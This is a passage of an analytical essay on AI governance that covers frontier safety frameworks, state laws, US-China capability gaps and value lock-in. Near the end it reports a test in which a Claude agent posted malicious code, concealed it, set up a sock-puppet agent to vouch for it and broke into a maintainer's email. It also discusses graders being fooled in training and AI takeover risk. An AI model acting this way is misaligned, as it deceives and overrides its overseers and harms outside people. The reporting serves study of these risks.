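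Each company also adapted the rule. Google DeepMind allows itself to consider what other companies have released, since releasing its own model adds little risk if a rival's is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. The company also argues that some safeguards help society only if "all relevant organisations" provide similar protection.

### The promises at Seoul

Governments without a leading model did much to spread the practice. Britain asked developers to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and Anthropic replied that it "would like to see all frontier developers adopt" them (*Responsible Capability Scaling*). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. The frameworks would define intolerable levels of risk, and the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below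 those levels. Four more companies joined later.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, though some may have done so since: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi and the American company Inflection. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents about other matters. Nine of the 11 American signatories had therefore kept their promise to publish a framework, compared with three of the nine others. The gap suggests that companies were more likely to publish a framework if they were in the country where the frameworks began, although American companies also had the most capable models and so the most reason to write one.

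The 12 frameworks differ most on the commitments that would be most demanding for companies. All of them describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, although a test that doesn't do this can easily miss a danger.

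### From company policy to law

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with help from hundreds of participants, including the large American companies. Its requirements clearly draw on the company frameworks. Developers who sign must define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached, and plan safeguards for each.

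California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The duty to comply is the most important addition, because a company that broke its own voluntary policy previously faced only embarrassment. But the company still chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the change and its reasons.

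| | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Safety levels that Anthropic defined | Four capability thresholds that Anthropic defined | Measurable risk tiers that the developer defines | The developer's own |
| Tests | At least every three months, or sooner after a large jump in computing power | No fixed tests, but a risk report every three to six months | Up-to-date evaluations for each serious risk | Whatever the developer's framework describes |
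| Duty to pause | Yes, if safeguards fall behind | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | None |
| Outside checks | No general requirement | Yearly review of procedures, and review of risk reports in some cases | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | No audit, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports to government | None | None | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
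| Largest fine | None | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar design but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

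The best argument that a leading developer's values spread is that Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) became a model for its competitors within months and for legislation within two years. Anthropic (2026) claims some of the credit, writing that encouraging such transparency rules was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". Anthropic has an interest in telling the history this way, but Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI and criticise the company on other points, also call companies' frameworks a foundation for these laws.

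Legislators adopted much less of the original constraint. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. Several AI companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53 includes neither the ban nor the audits. Similarly, Meta refused to sign the European code, even though its own framework includes conditions for halting development.

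Legislators also broadened the meaning of "catastrophe." Anthropic (2023) gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples. California's law sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The laws then began to influence the companies in turn. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. The second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, left it out. Three months later, the European code required every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the European and Californian rules, covers the same four. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and doubts that testing before release is the best way to handle it. It seems fairly clear that OpenAI would not have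 put manipulation back into a framework without the European code. This is market-access rule-setting, and it is better evidence of influence than most of what passed between the companies, because OpenAI had already dropped the topic when no rule required it.

### What Anthropic kept and dropped

In 2023 Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy, but it removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

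Anthropic gives three reasons for changing its policy. First, its tests gave much more ambiguous results than it expected. By 2025 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, federal politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for future models looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

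The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, its channels for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures. The old policy would have required protection against theft by most state hackers at a higher level of capability, but the new one only recommends this to the industry. Anthropic also added a public list of non-binding safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally.

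In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic must match them. The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. This somewhat supports the argument that a comfortable lead lets a developer be cautious, but leading developers have rarely been far enough apart for the promise to matter.

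The threshold for counting a model as highly capable is also high. Either the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. If better hardware and methods normally improve AI ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in the same time. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

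The old policy had a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed it, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic dropped the threshold because its models were approaching it. Still, outsiders had no way to make Anthropic keep it.

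In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) takes responsibility for the change and defends it. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and writes that a voluntary pause was never one of his core goals. METR's original proposal let a company continue if reckless competitors were racing ahead, provided it admitted that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first version had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it. Karnofsky also argues that the old policy created bad incentives, because a company that must stop when it crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it.

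That last argument is strong, but it applies to any rule that a company enforces on itself, so it supports outside enforcement more than it supports a weaker rule. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They were negative about version 3.0 at first but came to prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not have followed. But Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

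Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Google DeepMind's next version, published two months later, was stricter in two respects. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now responds to some risks before they reach its critical levels, and it raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. One update is weak evidence, but Google evidently didn't feel bound to follow Anthropic, which wrote the template. On the value of acting alone, Anthropic moved towards a position Google had already published in 2025, though it may not have copied Google, since both companies face the same competition.

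### Whether the frameworks changed conduct

The frameworks have affected deployed models. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required separate filters on the models' inputs and outputs, and cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Anthropic turned on these protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger. OpenAI did much the same two months later for its ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution. Two competitors accepted extra cost and annoyed some customers for the same reason, which is good evidence of a norm in deployed AI. Fear of lawsuits or of a real attack may have contributed, and Karnofsky is unsure that the result was worth the effort.

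Compliance was poorer where the frameworks were harder to meet. After its policy's first year, Anthropic reported several failures to follow it to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. The policy also required tests to show that the model was a safe distance from the danger level, but tests in one area weren't designed to do this. Anthropic judged, plausibly, that none of this made its models much less safe. But in several cases it responded by relaxing the rule, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

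In May 2025, eight days before it turned on the stronger protections, Anthropic again amended the policy so that its security standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky writes that some people had thought the standard covered such employees, and that covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy in less than three years.

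Google and xAI have also fallen short. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document about the model roughly three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July before finishing the framework it had promised at Seoul. These failures to publish on time don't show that either model was dangerous, but publishing is the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep. Nobody outside the companies can say how they would treat the promise to stop, because no company has announced that it reached the point where it would have to stop.

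### China's frameworks

Much of Chinese developers' safety testing developed with little influence from Anthropic. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already required them to test models before launch, mostly for political and illegal content. They report the results to the regulator, not to the public.

Work on catastrophic risks came later and looks more like the Western frameworks. In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that a developer must not accept, in areas such as biological weapons,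 cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework.

The order of events and the similar structure suggest that the Chinese drafters learned from foreign frameworks. But Chinese and Western scientists already shared the concern, and had agreed on a list of red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024, two months before Google's first framework and the Seoul commitments. The Chinese government's own *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2024, also discussed the loss of human control, and a second version a year later gave such risks more attention. Its drafters combined them with older Chinese concerns such as harmful content and social stability, which is close to what Acharya calls localisation. The Shanghai framework probably took its form from American practice, but most of the testing that companies have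 to do comes from Chinese regulation.

Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers published safety evaluations in 2025, and none of the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments is among the 12 that METR lists as having published safety frameworks. But one of those Seoul signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), made GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests for cyberattacks when the American government tested it in July 2026. A Chinese company can therefore adopt some of the practices in these frameworks without publishing one, and an American company that publishes one may not follow all of it.

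### Rival proposals for global rules

Both governments have also tried to influence AI norms through diplomacy, using very different methods. China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, in July 2025. Chinese diplomats emphasise the United Nations, national sovereignty and developing countries' access to AI, which appeals to governments of countries without a leading AI company. As with internet governance, China has more to gain from a forum where every state has a vote. Its proposals contain little about when a developer should stop development.

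The United States also used the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with China among its many co-sponsors. But under President Trump, the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That September the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A country with this position can still spread its practices through companies and products, but the position makes it much harder to turn a practice like the safety frameworks into an international obligation. It also leaves China with less competition where governments draft such obligations.

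The US and Chinese governments have come closest to agreeing on weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Trump and Xi reportedly reached a broader understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government needed to learn this from the other, since no president or general wants a machine to start a war without permission, and the Pentagon's own directive already calls for human judgment over the use of force. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because it covers an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds. Neither government could easily check how long the other's officers take.

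## Whether AI differs from the earlier technologies

Someone who believes that the leading AI developer will set the norms can accept the history of nuclear weapons, the internet, encryption and surveillance exports and still argue that AI is different. AI may help its developer design the next AI, which a bomb can't do for its owner. The developer may also be able to cut off a buyer it has come to dislike, whereas a camera keeps working after it is sold. And unlike a cipher, AI may make decisions. If AI does differ in these ways, the earlier cases are a poor guide.

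### How months could turn into dominance

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and did nothing to speed up research on better bombs. A lead in AI might grow by itself. Anthropic describes the process in roughly three steps:

1. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments.
2. The experiments lead to better training methods, which get more out of the same chips.
3. The resulting model does more of the research, so the next round goes faster.

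Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and AI doubles the pace of its research but not its rival's. After a year the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the rival has made one, so the lead has grown from six months to eighteen. But if AI doubles the rival's pace too, the lead doesn't grow, and the rival needs only three months to reach the leader's present position. The argument therefore requires AI to help the leader much more than it helps its rivals.

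Anthropic has reason to expect this because experiments need chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Washington also stopped chip smuggling and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers), Anthropic thinks the United States might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gained in 2028. Even so, Anthropic expects the contest to continue indefinitely, with the lead giving democracies time to write the rules.

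Some writers think a lead in AI could make one set of values last for an extremely long time. The philosopher William MacAskill calls such an event "value lock-in" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His historical example is Confucianism, which beat its rivals under China's Han dynasty and stayed influential for most of the next two thousand years. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but people can copy an AI system exactly, so it could pursue the same goals indefinitely. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described how an institution could keep many copies of its values and correct any that had changed. They thought such an institution might last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

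Lock-in explains how a dominant leader's values could last, but it assumes the leader is already dominant. MacAskill also regards lock-in as a danger, even when the values look good, because people would lose the chance to correct their moral mistakes. His argument is therefore hard to use in support of spreading one's own values through a lead in AI.

A team from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of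 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers. The decisive-lead argument requires that Anthropic's rivals are speeding up less, which a study of one company can't show.

### How far behind the followers are

Up to mid-2026, the measured gap was mostly shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, compares two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones on 70 separate hacking tasks and several simulated networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

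| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Months behind | Cost of the open and the closed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | $6.12 and $15.17 a task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | $0.28 and $12.50 a task |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 | $46 and $85 a run |

Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The new estimate covers only cyber skills, and AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has few of them. The estimate also compares models by release date, which leaves out any that the leading developers use only internally. If those developers hold back their best models for longer than the trailing developers do, the real gap is wider than the one between released models.

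In April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models should have caught up with them between August and November. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Uren (2026) had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the progress of open models had already made debate about access to Mythos pointless, but the test results make that conclusion look premature.

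Broader measures disagree on whether the gap is narrowing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Even nine months is below the low end of Anthropic's range.

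The gap is also partly under the leader's control. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. A follower that learns from the leader's model can stay close without being able to overtake it. Stopping distillation might therefore widen the gap even if American research didn't speed up. But that would mean stopping many companies at once. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones.

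Theft could quickly erase the leading developer's advantage. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he says that if a developer held such a system back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the methods for building it would leak or be stolen. He wants developers to pause further improvements to their methods until they can protect them. If he is right about security, a developer's lead would be hardest to keep once it had built superintelligence, which is also when the lead would matter most.

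In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that capability turns into power so quickly. They regard AI as a transformative technology but think that human and organisational change will set the pace. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but the drugs will still need years of clinical trials unless regulators find a better way to test them. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

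This is a good reply for hospitals, schools and police forces, which would adopt a leader's rules as slowly as its products. It is weaker for hacking and war, where a small team can use a new ability without waiting for the rest of society. Anthropic expects armies to deploy some new abilities within weeks. A state that could disable its rivals' defences might impose its rules on institutions that had hardly begun to adapt. In June, Drexel considered such a lead unlikely because it would take a breakthrough that rivals couldn't copy. He also noted that many optimistic researchers had become more sceptical of self-improving AI. METR's November findings make that second reason less convincing.

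The decisive-lead argument would look right if the leader's advantage, counting unreleased models, grew over several generations while AI did most of the research, and if other governments began accepting terms from the leader that they had previously refused. A wider gap alone wouldn't be enough, since the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946 and still couldn't get the Baruch Plan adopted.

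### When customers can leave

The maker of a hosted model keeps the kind of control that Sandvine lost when it left its servers behind in Pakistan. Geedge's remote updates give it nearly as much control, but a hosted model can also refuse individual requests.

All of this works only on customers who keep using the leader's model. They will do so as long as losing the better model would hurt them more than following its maker's rules. That depends largely on the kind of work. Sorting insurance claims gets no harder when a better model comes out. If open-weight models trail by about six months in this work too, a customer who needs today's best model for it can switch to an open-weight one in about six months. Defending a computer network does get harder, because the attackers have better models too. In such work, and in weapons or research where coming first matters, customers need the best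 model available, so they will depend on the leader as long as it leads.

Substitutes also have their own advantages. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.5 at advertised prices. Businesses and researchers also like being able to retrain a model and keep their data on their own systems, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

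A company could remain dependent on a model even after a good substitute appears, for two reasons. It may have built its records, staff training and quality checks around that model. It would also need computing capacity to run the substitute, and Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's capacity. If a customer left an American developer for a Chinese model but rented American servers to run it, the developer would lose its control over that customer, but the American government might keep some.

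The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that replacing a supplier can be much faster than removing its product. The department had a new supplier within a day but gave itself six months to remove Claude, so Anthropic lost its bargaining power long before the department stopped being a customer. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June is less informative because it lasted under three weeks, and few customers would rebuild their systems in that time.

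A harder problem for the argument is that the customers the leader's rules would restrict have the most reason to leave. A rule against helping censors gives a hospital no reason to switch providers, but it gives a censorship office a strong one, even if the other model is worse. Once the office switches, nobody enforces the rule on it. The leader's rules may end up binding mostly customers who would have behaved the same way without them.

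Hedlin would rather have American developers release open models with safeguards that users can't easily remove. Such models would reach the customers who leave, but AISI says that no current method guarantees safety once a model's weights are public.

The developer's continuing control would prove to be an advantage if customers who openly objected to a rule kept using the model and obeying the rule for at least a year after a comparable substitute appeared. Customers who do routine work would be the best test, because those who need the very best model have no substitute.

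### Decisions that nobody makes one at a time

A person chose whom to follow, whatever equipment the Ugandan police had. An AI agent that screens job applications or handles complaints makes many small judgements that its operator never sees. Suppose that agents built on one model carry out 100 million tasks a day, and that one task in a thousand raises a question of values, such as whether to tell a customer that a competitor sells the same thing for less. The agents would then face 100,000 such questions a day, and would tend to answer most of them the same way because they all had the same training.

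The most important difference from the earlier technologies is that agents' decisions become a deployed norm even if nobody has agreed to them. The maker of an agent doesn't have to persuade adopters of its values, as long as the adopters don't interfere. An adopter can still give the agent other instructions, and a shop will probably notice if its agent keeps sending customers elsewhere. But a slant that costs nobody money could go unnoticed for years. A norm that nobody has noticed is fragile, though, because people won't defend it when the next model behaves differently.

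The maker's influence also depends on whether training carries over to situations it didn't cover. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. A trainer can prescribe an agent's actions in some situations. In the rest, the agent follows a general bias, which training shifts only part of the way toward the prescribed behavior, so the trainer does best to over-correct. For example, to stop an AI model from flattering users, a developer might train it on blunter answers than the developer wants it to give.

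Over-correction helps only if the developer knows something about how different behaviours are connected. If any pattern of bias is possible, Gao and Wolitzky find that the benefit of carry-over vanishes and the trainer should work on the situations that matter most. Their result is a theorem about a simplified agent, so it can't show how far the training of Claude or ChatGPT carries over. But it does suggest that a developer would need to know something about these connections before it could count on a model to follow its values in situations it never trained for.

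### When the model's values are not its maker's

Christiano thinks developers may fail at this completely. In a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk for the coming year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%.

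These numbers are one expert's judgement, but the reasoning behind them doesn't require them to be exact. A model can earn high scores in training by helping people or by fooling the grader, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano's example comes from AISI's test of a Claude agent. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and broke into a maintainer's email. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which their models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

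A few incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, and models have got much better at following their makers' specifications in tests. An Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones. He and Christiano may not disagree much, because a model can behave well in the situations testers think of and badly when something unexpected blocks its task.

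If a model's values differ from its maker's, the agency argument counts against the claim that the leader sets the norms. The leader's market share would then spread unintended behavior to all its customers at once. American models already show a mild form of this when they repeat Chinese state media. In an AI takeover, the leader's lead would only have determined which laboratory lost control first, and its values would matter no more than anyone else's.

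This also weakens the decisive-lead argument. Anyone who expects the leader to dominate through superintelligence must also explain how the leader will control it. Faster research leaves less time to find a flaw in a model before it helps train its successor, and Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

Researchers could test the agency argument by giving agents from several makers the same work and the same instructions in many organisations. Agency would be strengthening the makers' influence if the agents' decisions differed in the ways their makers' specifications do, even in situations that training hadn't covered, and if those differences persisted after the organisations found out about them. If the decisions differed in ways that no specification describes, the models, rather than their makers' values, would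 be shaping how organisations behave.
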